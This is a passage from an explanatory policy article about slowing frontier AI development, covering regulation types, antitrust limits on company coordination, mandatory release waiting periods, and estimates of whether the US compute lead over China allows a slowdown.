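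Leicht sorts the possible rules into limits on inputs such as computing power, safety standards a company must meet before it continues, and limits on the speed of progress. Leicht thinks lasting rules would combine all three. The badly designed rules Leicht fears could shut down a company or ban new releases, so even a company that dislikes regulation has some reason to help design milder rules.

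Companies may not be able to arrange a common rule among themselves, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output or delay products. Good intentions aren't a reliable defence. Amodei calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they need government support. A company may announce its own 14-day wait and hope that others copy it, but a private agreement among all of them to wait 60 days would be much riskier legally. If Congress required the wait, companies wouldn't need an agreement.

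In Qi's model, each additional competitor makes every company release earlier, so a policy that increases competition also makes AI less safe. A common safety standard would reduce this conflict between competition and safety without reducing the number of companies.

### Whether the United States can afford to slow down

A US law wouldn't bind Chinese developers, so US developers could fall behind them, just as a company that acts alone could fall behind its rivals. Parrack, of the research organisation Forethought, argues that the US can take this risk. The US leads China in research by only a few months, but it has about nine times as much AI computing power.

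A leading US company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a leading Chinese one, which Parrack estimates would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The US company could therefore slow down considerably and still keep up. For example, if a severe restriction on new models cut its pace to 68% of normal, it would still be about 1.3 times as fast as the Chinese company. The United States would also have far more computing power than China for running AI in its economy and armed forces.

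Parrack adds that the lead in research isn't secure anyway. China could erase much of it by stealing a model's weights or by training its own models on the output of American ones (distillation). Slowing down would give US companies time to improve their security. The AI Futures Project argues that it would also slow China somewhat, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less valuable research to steal.

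Parrack considers several ways the argument could fail, including that China might pool its computing power while US companies can't. If five US companies each had a fifth of the American total, each would have only 1.8 times as much computing power as a single Chinese project, and by Parrack's conversion its research would be about 1.35 times as fast. A restriction that cut a company to 68% of that pace would leave it slower than China. The US advantage would also shrink if export controls failed and China bought many more advanced chips. A 14-day wait would be manageable in either case, since it would set each company back by only a few days per model.

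Advocates of a much longer slowdown think even a large lead is not enough. Lifland wants an international agreement because the slowdown he favors would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China would last. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the US develop AI as slowly as it could without losing. Leicht, by contrast, expects Congress and the president to act with or without a deal, because they no longer see competition with China as enough reason to leave AI alone.

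The length of a waiting period also affects whether a developer falls behind. Mantell and Stewart report that in October the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity. Many of these open-weight models are Chinese. If the gap is similar in AI research, a US company with a 60- to 90-day wait would still be using better models than the open-weight ones. Under the nine-month rule that the AI Futures Project suggested, it would be using worse models than its Chinese rivals could download for free.
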